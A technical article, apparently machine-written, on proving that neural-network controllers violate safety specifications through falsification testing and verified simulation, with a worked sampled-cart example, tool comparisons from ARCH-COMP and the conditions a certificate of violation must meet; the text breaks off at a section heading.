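# Falsification by verified simulation: proving that a neural-network controller violates a safety specification

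## Neural-network controllers, safety specifications and what counts as a violation

Falsification by verified simulation is a method for proving that a neural-network controller violates a safety specification. The controller is a trained network that reads a physical system's state at regular intervals and sets a force, torque or turn rate to steer it. The safety specification says which states the system must stay in or avoid for a stated time. An engineer who suspects a fault can simulate the system and look for a run that leaves the permitted region. Ordinary simulation makes small numerical errors, so such a run is evidence of a violation but not a proof. Verified simulation computes a set around the run that provably contains the true trajectory. If that whole set lies outside the permitted region at some moment, the system violates the specification, at least for the mathematical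 model of the system.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why a neural network might be used as a controller. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original controller is a set of lookup tables that take up more than 2 GB, too much for older avionics, while 45 small networks that approximate the tables need about 3 MB. But nobody can fully specify what those networks should output. Their designers have example data, which give the desired output only at isolated points, and training does not guarantee a correct network even where a full specification exists. Clavière and colleagues therefore require that the two aircraft not collide, and give the network no specification of its own.

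### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers such as positions, velocities and angles, and it changes according to a differential equation

x′ = f(x, u),

where x′ is the rate of change of x and u is the control input. The usual assumption on f is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how sharply f can change as x changes. It ensures that the equation has exactly one solution from each starting state.

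A feedforward network computes the control input u by passing the state x through a series of layers. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) defines the output of layer i as yᵢ = μ(Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where y₀ = x, Wᵢ is a weight matrix, bᵢ is a bias vector and μ is an activation function applied to each entry. Common choices of μ are ReLU, which is max(0, z), and the S-shaped sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent. The last layer often has no activation function. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network is a deterministic function N that always produces the same u for the same state.

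These controllers usually run on digital hardware, so the network reads the state only at times 0, h, 2h and so on, and its output stays constant until the next reading. This is called sample-and-hold, and h is the control period. Between the readings at kh and (k+1)h, the plant follows x′ = f(x, N(x(kh))), where N(x(kh)) is the constant input. Joining these pieces end to end gives one continuous run. Clavière and colleagues prove that exactly one such run starts from each initial state, by applying the standard existence and uniqueness theorem for differential equations once per period.

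Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, assume that the network computes its output instantaneously, while Clavière and colleagues allow it up to a full period, so that a command based on one reading takes effect only at the next. These are different systems, so a proof about one is not a proof about the other. The rest of the discussion uses the instantaneous version, which is simpler.

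Dutta and colleagues also add a disturbance w(t) to the equation to represent uncontrolled influences, such as wind, whose size has a known bound. The initial state and the disturbance signal together then determine the run.

### The specification and its negation

Three things pin down a safety specification for a given loop: an initial set X₀ of states in which the system may start, a safe set S, and a time horizon T. Write φ(t, x₀) for the state at time t of the run that starts at x₀. The specification is then

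for all x₀ in X₀ and all t in [0, T]: φ(t, x₀) is in S.

Some authors instead specify an unsafe set, which is everything outside S. In the ACAS Xu study, the initial set consists of encounters in which the other aircraft has just reached the sensor range of 8,000 feet and is heading inside it. The unsafe set is every state in which the two planes are less than 500 feet apart, and the horizon is 20 seconds.

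Negating the formula turns both occurrences of "all" into "some":

for some x₀ in X₀ and some t in [0, T]: φ(t, x₀) is not in S.

A controller violates a safety specification if the system is unsafe at just one moment, starting from just one allowed initial state. If the model includes disturbances, the specification must hold for all of them within the bound, so a refutation can use whichever one is worst for the controller.

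The two formulas require very different kinds of proof. X₀ normally contains infinitely many states, and Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that no finite batch of simulations can establish a claim about all of them. A single genuine violating run, however, disproves the specification. Clavière and colleagues likewise say that falsification, the search for a violating run, can prove a system unsafe but never safe. A computed run only approximates a true one, so a violation found in simulation may not be genuine.

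The same asymmetry applies to time. A proof of safety must cover every instant, including those between readings, whereas a refutation can use a single convenient instant. Clavière and colleagues fault an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for checking only a discrete set of moments.

### A two-neuron example

A system small enough to work out by hand makes these definitions concrete. A cart of unit mass moves along a frictionless track. Its state is the pair (x, v), where x from here on means the position alone and v is the velocity. The control input is a force, so

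x′ = v, v′ = u.

The network has one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons and no biases. The first neuron receives −x and the second receives x, neither makes any use of v, and the output layer subtracts the second from the first:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

For positive x, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives x, so u = −x. For negative x, the first gives −x and the second gives 0, so u is again −x. The network therefore acts as a spring that pulls the cart towards the origin. No controller of practical interest is this simple, but the simplicity lets the reader check every later calculation against an exact answer.

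Let the control period be 0.1 seconds. Suppose the network reads position xₖ and velocity vₖ at the start of a period. The force is then −xₖ until the next reading. Integrating once gives the velocity after a time s within the period, and integrating again gives the position:

v = vₖ − s xₖ,
x = xₖ + s vₖ − (s²/2) xₖ.

Setting s = 0.1 yields the update from one reading to the next:

xₖ₊₁ = 0.995 xₖ + 0.1 vₖ,
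vₖ₊₁ = −0.1 xₖ + vₖ.

Each period multiplies the state by the matrix A with rows (0.995, 0.1) and (−0.1, 1). The update is exact because a constant force produces motion that is quadratic in time.

The initial set is x in [0.9, 1] and v in [−0.05, 0.05]. The specification is that |x| stays at or below 1.05 for 4 seconds, which is 40 control periods.

If the network acted continuously, with u = −x at every instant, x² + v² would stay constant, because its derivative is 2xv + 2v(−x) = 0. No run could then get further from the origin than √(1² + 0.05²), about 1.001, and the specification would hold comfortably. With sample-and-hold, however, the force is based on a position that is slightly out of date, by half a period on average, and this lag adds energy to the motion. The matrix A has determinant 0.995 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.005, and its eigenvalues are a complex pair of modulus √1.005. The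 cart's swings therefore grow by about a quarter of a percent per sampling period, or some 10 percent over the 4 seconds, while the limit of 1.05 allows growth of only about 5 percent.

A seemingly minor modelling detail, such as whether the network acts continuously or through a sample-and-hold, can therefore decide the outcome, even on larger examples. In the yearly comparison of verification tools by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the tool immrax treats the network as acting continuously and finds that a pendulum controller fails its specification, while three tools that keep the sample-and-hold verify it.

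### What an enclosure of all runs can settle

The standard way to prove safety is to follow all the runs at once. The reachable set R(t) is the set of all states the system can be in at time t when it starts anywhere in X₀, and the specification holds exactly when R(t) lies inside S for every t up to T. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) also describes working backwards in time from the unsafe set to find the states that lead into it. The forward version suits problems where the initial set is given.

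For nonlinear plants, nobody can compute R(t) exactly in general. Clavière et al. and Dutta et al. both note that the underlying question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Tools instead compute an enclosure, or over-approximation, which is a set that contains R(t) and probably some states that no run ever visits. If the enclosure stays inside S throughout, then so does R(t), and the specification holds. The extra states make the test stricter but don't invalidate this argument.

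If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, the overlap may contain a state that some run reaches, or it may be all surplus, and we can't tell which from the enclosure alone. The surplus can be large, as in the cart example. The crudest enclosure is an upright box, computed by applying the exact update to the box, drawing the smallest upright box around the slanted result, and repeating. After one period this gives x in [0.8905, 1] and v in [−0.15, −0.04], which is reasonable. After 22 periods the box is still within the limit of 1.05 on either side, but after 23 periods, at 2.3 seconds, it extends past the limit to x ≈ −1.107. Yet multiplying the corners of the initial set by A 23 times shows that the leftmost position any run can have at that instant is about −0.763, so all of the overlap is surplus. It would be wrong to report a violation at 2.3 seconds, and we can't tell from the box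 whether a run breaks the limit later.

An enclosure of all runs can refute a specification only if the whole enclosure lies outside S at the same moment. Because the enclosure contains every run, this requires the controller to fail from every initial state simultaneously. A controller that fails only from one corner of X₀ will never meet this condition, however tight the enclosure. Verified simulation avoids this problem by shrinking the initial set. With a single initial state and no disturbances, there is only one run to enclose, and the enclosure refutes the specification if that run is outside S by more than the enclosure's width.

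### The three verdicts

A verification tool can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use these terms for the widely applicable verifier they describe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, and Sasaki and colleagues use them to record the results of every tool. For a safety specification, "verified" means the tool has enclosed all runs and the enclosure stays inside the safe set. "Falsified" means it has found a violating run, although tools differ in whether they back that run with an enclosure or accept an ordinary simulation. "Unknown" means the tool has stopped without either result.

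Xie and Alanwar write that the answer "unknown" "carries no information", because it occurs for unsafe systems and also for safe ones with loose enclosures. They therefore reject reading it as a mild warning about the controller. Their experiments compare two methods that differ only in the type of polynomial that approximates the nonlinear functions, and on some closed loops the answer changes from unknown to proven. The controller and the specification were the same in both runs, so the "unknown" must have come from the method. In the tool comparison, JuliaReach likewise returns "unknown" for a quadrotor controller that looks fine in simulation and that two other tools verify.

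A tool that returns "unknown" can often refine its analysis. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe divides the region of states into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately, which tightens the enclosures but takes more computing. This may eventually turn "unknown" into "verified" if the system is safe, but it can't if the system is unsafe, because a valid enclosure has to include the bad runs as well. The method of Xie and Alanwar can answer only "proven" or "unknown", so it always answers "unknown" for an unsafe system. To reach "falsified", a tool needs a candidate for the bad run, which usually comes from testing.

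## How testing finds violating runs, and why an ordinary run is not a proof

A falsification tool looks for a violating run by repeatedly picking an input, simulating the system, and scoring the run by how close it came to breaking the specification. It uses the scores so far to pick the next input, and stops when a run breaks the specification or it reaches its limit on simulations. The input is whatever the specification leaves open, such as the initial state, a disturbance, or a signal supplied over time, like a driver's throttle position. Tools usually describe a signal by a few values, called control points, and fill in the rest by a fixed rule, such as holding each value until the next.

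### Scoring a run

The score is called robustness, and for a safety specification it is a signed distance from violation. In the cart example, where |x| must stay at or below 1.05 for 4 seconds, the robustness of a run is the minimum of 1.05 − |x(t)| over that time. A positive score means the run stayed within the limit by at least that much, and a negative score means it broke the limit.

Suppose the cart starts at rest. The exact update from the previous section gives these scores:

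- From x = 0.9 it swings to about −0.973, so the robustness is 1.05 − 0.973 = 0.077.
- From x = 0.95 it swings to about −1.028, so the robustness is 0.022.
- From x = 1 it swings to about −1.082, so the robustness is −0.032.

A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish the first two runs, but the scores show that the cart comes closer to a violation when it starts further out. A straight line through the first two scores reaches zero near x = 0.971, so an optimiser would next try a starting position beyond that and would find the violation.

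Most falsification tools accept much richer requirements than "stay in this set". Engineers write them in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language that has "and", "or" and "not", plus "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window. The standard rules compute a formula's robustness from the scores of its parts. A comparison such as v < 120 scores 120 − v. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest. Some tools use a different scale. For example, *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) uses a score between 0 and 1 that is exactly 0 when the run violates the requirement.

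These rules can mislead an optimiser when a formula mixes quantities with different units. For example, one requirement for a car's automatic transmission is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the score is the larger of the two parts' scores. If the engine peaks at 3,500 and the speed at 30, the engine part scores 500 and the speed part 5. The robustness is then 500, which does not reflect how close the speed is to its limit. The tool ForeSee avoids this by searching over the structure of the formula and scoring one chosen part at a time.

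### Choosing the next input

The simplest strategy, and the usual baseline, is to draw inputs at random and ignore the scores. This works well when violations are common. Global optimisation uses the scores to concentrate on promising inputs while still exploring elsewhere. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight current tools in the falsification category of ARCH, the yearly competition whose verification results came up earlier. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck where no nearby input is better. It also lets an engineer add a hand-written score based on knowledge of the system. Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores and uses its predictions to pick the next input.

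A new tool, GLLMPro, uses a large language model to suggest which inputs to simulate next. The prompt contains the requirement, the permitted inputs and the scores of earlier runs, and the model returns up to eight new inputs at a time. A filter discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried, and the tool simulates the rest. Because the model only suggests inputs, a bad suggestion wastes at most one simulation.

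For neural-network control loops, *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) trains a second network to predict how the starting state must change to shift a later state by a given amount. The search can then aim at a chosen point in the unsafe set by simulating a run, measuring how far it missed the target, correcting the starting state, and repeating. In the paper's experiments, this took far fewer runs than S-TaLiRo, the predecessor of Ψ-TaLiRo.

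When a single simulation takes hours, even a few hundred runs may be too many. Some tools therefore fit a surrogate, a faster approximation of the system, to a small number of simulations and search the surrogate instead. ARIsTEO fits a linear formula that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. FReaK, covered in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), also fits a linear model, but in terms of nonlinear functions of the state. It computes the model's reachable set and uses optimisation to find the least robust trajectory inside it. This resembles a verification method, but the reachable set is that of the surrogate and may not contain every run of the original system.

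A violation on the surrogate may therefore be a spurious counterexample, one that does not occur in the system itself. Surrogate-based tools check for this by running the candidate input on the original model. If the violation does not occur there, ARIsTEO and FReaK use the new data to improve the surrogate. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes a version of the tool FlexiFal that instead adds a constraint to exclude the spurious candidate, then searches again.

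This check removes the surrogate's error but not the simulator's. In the experiments of Kundu and colleagues, the "actual" system is itself a model, and the simulator solves its differential equations numerically. A candidate that passes the check violates the specification in simulation, but the exact solution of the equations might not.

### Results on a neural-network benchmark

One of the competition's benchmarks is a neural-network controller that holds a magnet at a reference position above an electromagnet. The tool chooses how the reference varies between 1 and 3 over 40 seconds. The permitted error is 0.005 plus 0.03 times the reference, or 0.065 when the reference is 2. Whenever the error exceeds this limit, it must return to the permitted range within 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second.

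Each tool gets ten trials of at most 1,500 simulations. The competition runs two versions. In the first, tools may use any piecewise continuous reference signal whose jumps are at least 3 seconds apart. In the second, the signal has exactly three constant segments. All the methods below found a violation in all ten trials of the versions they entered, and the numbers show the mean number of simulations they needed to find one. The FReaK figures are from 2025 because it did not take part in 2026.

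| Method | Free signal | Three segments |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 38.6 | 277.2 |
| ForeSee | 72.9 | 126.6 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 366.9 | 75.9 |
| GLLMPro | not entered | 158.2 |
| FReaK (2025) | 2.0 | 37.2 |

Random sampling beats both ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo with the free signal, but the guided tools are clearly better with three segments. The comparison is rough, because the free version lets each tool use its own signal shapes and Ψ-TaLiRo uses a single budget for all of a model's requirements. Still, an optimiser doesn't always help, and it matters more when violations are rare. Raising the factor from 0.03 to 0.04 allows a larger error, which makes the requirement harder to violate. With the higher factor, GLLMPro found a violation in all ten trials of the three-segment version, ForeSee in five and Ψ-TaLiRo in none.

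Another benchmark, a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, shows that a search can fail even when a violation exists. In 2025, FReaK found a violation in all ten trials with a free signal, after 45.1 simulations on average, while no other tool that tried it found one. In 2026, without FReaK, no tool found a violation, although the organisers had not changed the benchmark.

### What "validation of results" meant

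Until 2021 the competition's organisers collected only success rates. That year they also asked for the violating inputs and re-ran them, according to *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021). A validator built into the tool FalStar ran each input on a reference copy of the model in the simulation program Simulink. It checked whether the input was within the permitted range, whether the new run broke the requirement, and whether the reported robustness was consistent with that result.

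This caught many ordinary mistakes. One participant had copied a requirement wrongly, another had pasted the wrong data, and FalStar's own earlier results for one requirement had used the wrong time bounds. It also exposed a weakness in FalCAuN, a tool that checks runs on a simplified model in which time and signal values are discrete. FalCAuN had reported 49 violations of one transmission requirement, but the validator confirmed none of them, because on the full model those runs came close to violating the requirement without doing so.

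Re-running a simulator does not rule out numerical error, however. If both runs use the same solver with the same settings, they make the same errors and their results agree. When Ernst and colleagues re-ran FalStar's results in FalStar, the difference in robustness was exactly zero for most experiments. They rightly conclude that saving and reloading the data did no damage, but the match does not show how closely the run follows the differential equation.

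Small numerical differences were so common that the validator could not require a negative score. The organisers accepted a slightly positive one if the tool had reported a violation. For the magnet requirement the tolerance was 0.1, which they call "somewhat loose". With that tolerance, any run reported as a violation would pass the check on its score. Every part of the formula compares the magnet's error with the permitted error, so under the standard rules no run can score more than the permitted error, which is at most 0.005 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.095. Even a magnet that followed its reference perfectly would have scored below 0.1 and counted as a violation if a tool had reported it as one. The validator confirmed every violation reported for that requirement.

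A re-run with a different solver is better evidence. For the tool zlscheck, all the models were rewritten by hand in another programming language, with a simple integration method called forward Euler. Each violation was then tried on the corresponding Simulink model and discarded if it did not recur. Two solvers can still share an error, and neither by itself gives a bound on that error.

### Where an ordinary run goes wrong

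The main source of error is usually time discretisation. A solver advances a differential equation in steps and approximates the motion within each one. Every step adds a small error, and the next step starts from the slightly wrong state. Good solvers estimate the error of each step and shorten the step if the estimate is too large, but the estimate is not a guaranteed bound. It also covers only a single step, whereas whether a simulated violation is real depends on the error accumulated over all the steps leading to it.

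Discretisation can also hide a violation. If the limit in the cart example were 1.081, the run from (1, 0) would break it, because the cart reaches about −1.0816. But the cart reaches that position between two readings, and the lowest position at any reading is about −1.0805, so a tool that checked only the readings would miss the violation.

Rounding is a much smaller error at first. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, and even the control period of 0.1 seconds has no exact binary form. Errors of this size normally stay negligible in a stable system, but if a system doubles small differences every tenth of a second, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 0.1 in 5 seconds. Ernst and colleagues saw differences of 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰ after moving from one MATLAB release to the next, although they could not rule out an accidental change in a parameter.

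Rounding can also make a valid input near a limit appear invalid. In the 2026 competition, the validator rejected some inputs to an engine model because their recorded throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees, and the rules required a smaller angle. Khandait and colleagues found that the true values were just below 61.2, and therefore legal, but the file format had rounded them up.

Switching events cause larger errors. Many systems change their equations when the state crosses a threshold, as when a gearbox changes gear, and the solver has to find the moment of crossing. If the state crosses and returns within one step, the solver may miss the event. If it places the event 0.01 seconds late, a car travelling at 30 metres per second is simulated with the old equations for an extra 0.3 metres. In a sample-and-hold loop, every reading is also a switching event, because the control input can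 jump at that moment. Reading times, unlike threshold crossings, are known in advance, so a well-designed simulation ends a step at each one.

The network itself can turn a small error into a large one. If it outputs one of a few fixed commands, such as turn left or turn right, a tiny error in the state near the boundary between two commands can change which one it outputs. The computed run and the true run then separate quickly, and computing later steps more accurately doesn't bring them back together.

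Finally, the result depends on settings that may not appear in the model's equations, such as the solver, its error tolerance, and the rule for filling in an input signal between its control points. Stiff equations, which combine very fast and very slow changes, are especially sensitive to these settings. The competition's engine model is stiff, and Ernst and colleagues suggest that this may be why one tool's results for it differed from theirs by far more than the tolerance.

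### A false alarm

The cart is simple enough to show a false alarm in full. Suppose the controller, the initial set and the 4-second horizon stay the same, but the limit is relaxed to |x| ≤ 1.1. The position at any moment is a linear function of the initial state, so its extremes occur at corners of the initial set. Runs from the corners stay within about 1.083 of the origin, so the relaxed specification holds for every initial state.

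Now simulate the cart from (1, 0) by forward Euler with a step of 0.1 seconds. This method assumes that position and velocity keep changing at their current rates until the end of the step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.1 vₖ,
vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − 0.1 xₖ.

The velocity update is exact because the force is constant between readings, but the position update ignores the change in velocity during the step and so leaves out the term −0.005 xₖ. After the first step, Euler's method puts the cart at 1, while its true position is 0.995. Leaving out the term also raises the determinant of the update matrix from 1.005 to 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01, so the simulated swings grow by about half a percent per step, twice as fast as the true ones.

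The two runs look like this near the far end of the first swing:

| Time (seconds) | Forward Euler | True sampled run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | −1.079 | −1.018 |
| 2.9 | −1.119 | −1.049 |
| 3.0 | −1.148 | −1.070 |
| 3.1 | −1.165 | −1.080 |
| 3.2 | −1.171 | −1.080 |

The Euler run passes the −1.1 limit at 2.9 seconds and reaches about −1.171. The true run turns back at about −1.082, between the last two readings. A falsification tool would give the Euler run a robustness of 1.1 − 1.171 = −0.071 and report a violation, although the true run has a robustness of about 0.018. Re-running the same simulation would produce exactly the same false alarm.

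A more accurate simulation would remove the false alarm in this example. A second-order solver that restarts at each reading follows the cart exactly, apart from rounding, because the motion between readings is quadratic. Euler with a shorter step also works here: with ten steps of 0.01 seconds per control period and the force held constant, the lowest position is about −1.090 and the alarm disappears. But the same run would still raise a false alarm if the limit were 1.085. Better simulation shrinks the range of limits that give a wrong verdict, and most plants have no exact solution from which to calculate how much of that range remains.

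In practice, engineers repeat a suspicious run with smaller steps or another solver and check whether the violation persists. If a careful simulation leaves the safe set by a wide margin and every repeat shows the same violation, there is little reason to doubt it. But this conclusion still depends on a judgement about the solver's accuracy, which is weakest when the margin is small or the system magnifies errors. A proof needs a bound on the distance between the computed run and the true one. Guaranteed integration, covered in a later section, provides such a bound.

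### What testing does better

Peltomäki and Porres call falsification "sound", because any fault it reports is real, but not complete, because it can miss faults. That is correct for the system as they define it, a deterministic function from inputs to outputs. If this function is a simulator, the fault is real for the simulator. If it is a physical device on a test bench, the device really did fail, and the test involved no numerical integration. Their method fixes each input signal before the test starts so that it can run on real hardware.

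Testing also needs far less information than verified simulation. A testing tool can treat the system as a black box, running it without inspecting it, whereas computing an enclosure requires the plant's equations and the network's weights. Kundu and colleagues point out that writing a faithful formal model of a highly autonomous vehicle may not be practical. STL adds little difficulty for a testing tool, even with a nested requirement like the magnet's, because the tool only has to score a finished run.

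Testing also scales well, because each test requires only one simulation. The competition includes a model of an F-16 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system with 16 continuous variables, and Ψ-TaLiRo finds a simulated crash in all ten trials, after 123 simulations on average. Trying to enclose all the runs of such a model could easily end in "unknown".

Testing passes an initial state and, where the model has them, a disturbance signal to verified simulation as a candidate. Most falsification tools stop at the first negative score, but letting the optimiser continue can help, because a run that breaks the limit by more leaves more room for the width of the enclosure. In the cart example with the original limit of 1.05, a start at rest from x = 0.98 breaks the specification by only about 0.01, while a start from x = 1 breaks it by about 0.03 and is the better candidate to certify.

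## What a certificate of violation has to show

In the cart example, testing found a good candidate for a violation, the run that starts at rest from x = 1. A certificate of violation uses that run to prove that the controller violates the safety specification, and records the proof so that someone else can check it. The proof depends on one short proposition.

### The proposition

Let x₀ be a state, t a time and E a set of states. Suppose that

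1. x₀ is in the initial set X₀, and t is in [0, T];
2. E contains φ(t, x₀), the true state at time t of the run from x₀;
3. no state in E is in the safe set S.

Then the specification is false.

The true state φ(t, x₀) is in E, and nothing in E is in S, so φ(t, x₀) is not in S. The specification requires φ(t, x₀) to be in S for every x₀ in X₀ and every t in [0, T], so this x₀ and t are a counterexample.

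Nearly all the work goes into showing that E contains the true state, whose exact position in E doesn't have to be known. A tool shows this one control period at a time. Suppose E_k contains the true state at reading k. The tool computes a set U_k that contains the network's output for every state in E_k, then a set E_{k+1} that contains every state the plant can reach one period later, starting in E_k with a constant input from U_k. The true state at the next reading must be in E_{k+1}. Since E₀ contains x₀, every set E_k contains the true state at reading k. The next two sections explain how to compute these sets.

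A certificate is invalid if its starting state x₀ lies outside the initial set that the benchmark specifies. In the 2021 competition, a pendulum benchmark allowed starting angles from 1.0 to 1.2. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, record that JuliaReach found a violation by starting from the highest allowed value of each coordinate. The 2026 version allows angles only up to 1.175, so a certificate that starts from 1.2 does not prove a violation of the current benchmark, however good its enclosures are.

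### The cart at 3 seconds

Three seconds is 30 control periods, so the state at that time is A³⁰ times the initial state. Working out the first row of A³⁰ gives

x(3) = −1.0703 x₀ + 0.1558 v₀,

where x₀ and v₀ are the initial position and velocity. From (1, 0), the position is −1.0703. The limit is −1.05, so the violation margin, the distance between the true state and the safe set, is about 0.020. This is also the first reading at which the run is over the limit, since at 2.9 seconds the cart is still at −1.0494.

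For most plants, a tool can compute only an enclosure of the state. If the enclosure of x(3) is [−1.075, −1.065], every value in it is below −1.05, so the specification is false. An enclosure of [−1.095, −1.045] does not prove a violation. Nine tenths of it is outside the safe set, but the true state could be −1.046, which is safe.

Over the whole initial set, with x₀ in [0.9, 1] and v₀ in [−0.05, 0.05], x(3) ranges from −1.078, for the run that starts at (1, −0.05), to −0.955, for the run that starts at (0.9, 0.05). This range includes values on both sides of the limit, so as an enclosure of all runs it is inconclusive, even though one run does reach −1.078. Checking a different time wouldn't help either, because the run that starts at rest from 0.9 never gets further than 0.973 from zero.

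### Checks for different requirements

The condition that no state in E is safe takes a different form for each kind of requirement. The 2026 benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe include most of the common kinds.

The easiest specification to refute is a safe box, where each coordinate has its own permitted range. A state is outside the box if any coordinate is out of range, so the enclosure's bounds for just one coordinate need to lie entirely above the upper limit or entirely below the lower one. An airplane benchmark has twelve state variables, and its specification limits the sideways position and three angles to [−1, 1]. An enclosure in which the sideways position is between 1.01 and 1.3 refutes this specification, however loose the bounds on the angles are. The other eleven coordinates still need valid enclosures at earlier steps, because they affect how the sideways position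 changes.

Proving that a run enters an unsafe set requires an enclosure that lies inside the set, so every coordinate that the set restricts has to be in range at the same time. In a benchmark on controlling the attitude of a rigid body, the unsafe set is a box in all six state variables, so a certificate would have to satisfy twelve inequalities at once. In a navigation benchmark, the obstacle is a square with sides of length 1, and only the robot's two position coordinates matter. A run that clips a corner of the square is a violation, but certifying it requires an enclosure small enough to fit inside the part of the square that the run crosses.

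Some requirements relate several coordinates to each other, so they cannot be checked one coordinate at a time. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, the speed must not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054 d, where d is the distance to the other craft. The check computes a lower bound on the speed minus this limit over the whole enclosure. If the bound is positive, every state in the enclosure is too fast. Suppose both position coordinates are in [70, 71] and both velocity components are in [0.29, 0.30]. The speed is then at least 0.29 × √2 ≈ 0.4101. The distance is at most 71 × √2 ≈ 100.41, so the limit is at most 0.4063 and the violation is certain. If the velocity components are known only to be in [0.28, 0.30], the speed could be as low as 0.396 and the check is inconclusive.

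Bounds of this kind can be much too loose when a quantity occurs more than once in the formula. For x in [1, 2], the expression x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated and returns [−1, 1]. This can make a check inconclusive but never wrong. For polynomial constraints, Wright and Stark (2020), in *Technical Report*, try the interval bound first because it takes less computation. If the result contains zero, they substitute the formulas that enclose the state into the constraint, which keeps track of repeated quantities.

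A certificate must also show that the violation happens while the specification applies. The pendulum's angle has to be in [0, 1] only from 0.5 to 1 second. Its starting angles are all 1 or more, so almost every run begins outside that range, but a certificate with a violation time of 0.3 seconds would not prove a violation.

### Instants, intervals and missed deadlines

An enclosure can cover an instant or a stretch of time. An enclosure over [2.9, 3.0] contains every state that the run passes through between those two times. For the cart started from (1, 0), this includes positions from −1.0494 to −1.0703, so even a perfectly tight enclosure straddles the limit. The enclosure at the instant 3.0 lies entirely beyond the limit, which proves the violation. Over the next period, the cart moves from −1.0703 to −1.0805, so a tight enclosure of that whole period would also prove it. To show that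 a run leaves a safe set or enters an unsafe one, an enclosure at an instant is enough and usually gives the sharper result.

A goal with a deadline is different. One benchmark, a cart with a rotating weight inside it, must reach a small target region within 5 seconds. This is not a safety specification in the sense used so far, because it requires each run to be in the target at some time:

for all x₀ in X₀, for some t in [0, 5]: φ(t, x₀) is in the target.

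The specification that every run reaches the target within 5 seconds is violated if some run stays outside the target throughout [0, 5]. A certificate therefore needs enclosures of such a run over time intervals that together cover all 5 seconds, and every enclosure must be disjoint from the target. The coordinate that separates the enclosure from the target can differ between intervals. Wright and Stark apply the same rule to "eventually", which is false only where the inner condition is false over the entire time window.

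Enclosures only at the readings would not cover the times between them. Our cart, started from (1, 0), passes −1.081 only between two readings. If its goal were to reach x ≤ −1.081 within 4 seconds, a certificate based on the readings alone would wrongly show a violation. A single instant is again enough when the goal applies at one fixed time, as in the navigation benchmark, where the robot must be in the goal region at exactly 6 seconds.

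For nested requirements in signal temporal logic, each part of the formula is marked true, false or unknown at each time, and fixed rules combine these values. "A and B" is false if either part is false, even if the other is unknown, while "A or B" is false only if both parts are false. Ishii and Goldsztejn (2017), in *HySIA*, apply this approach to a ball bouncing on a moving table. They require that, at every moment in the first 10 time units, the ball's height exceeds 2 at some point in the next 5 units. Refuting this requires showing one moment in those 10 units after which the ball stays at or below 2 for the next 5.

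### Disturbances and free choices

A refutation needs only one admissible disturbance w, so the certificate can specify a convenient one and enclose the run under that disturbance. In the proposition, φ(t, x₀) becomes φ(t, x₀, w), and the first condition also requires w to be admissible.

The cart shows why fixing the disturbance helps. Take the relaxed limit of 1.1, which every undisturbed run respects, and let wind push the cart with a force of at most 0.02 in either direction, so that v′ = u + w. A constant push w shifts the point about which the cart swings from 0 to w. From (1, 0), the position at 3.1 seconds is then

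w − 1.0805 (1 − w).

This value is −1.122 when w = −0.02, which violates the limit, and −1.039 when w = 0.02, which does not. An enclosure that covers all admissible winds must contain both values, so it is inconclusive even though the initial state is a single point. Fixing w = −0.02 leaves a single run, which violates the limit by 0.022.

The disturbance may also be a person's decision. In VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the networks issue an advisory every second and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a short list. The specification covers all possible choices, but some tools can't handle them all efficiently, so the organisers allow simplified versions in which the pilot always picks the middle value or always picks the worst one. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach both verify the system with middle choices and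 find a violation with the worst ones. The violation disproves the full specification, because the pilot is allowed to make those choices, whereas the verification applies only to a pilot who always picks the middle value. A certificate has to list the accelerations chosen, since "the worst one" depends on the state at the time.

The same one-sidedness applies when an analysis covers only some of the possible disturbances. JuliaReach models the disturbance in a car benchmark as an unknown constant. If the disturbance can vary over time, a proof of success for all constants leaves out most of the possibilities, but a failure under one constant would still prove a violation. The method in *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) likewise guarantees its "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts for one fixed input signal, so if other inputs are possible, only an "unsafe"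 verdict is still guaranteed.

### Starting from a point or from a small box

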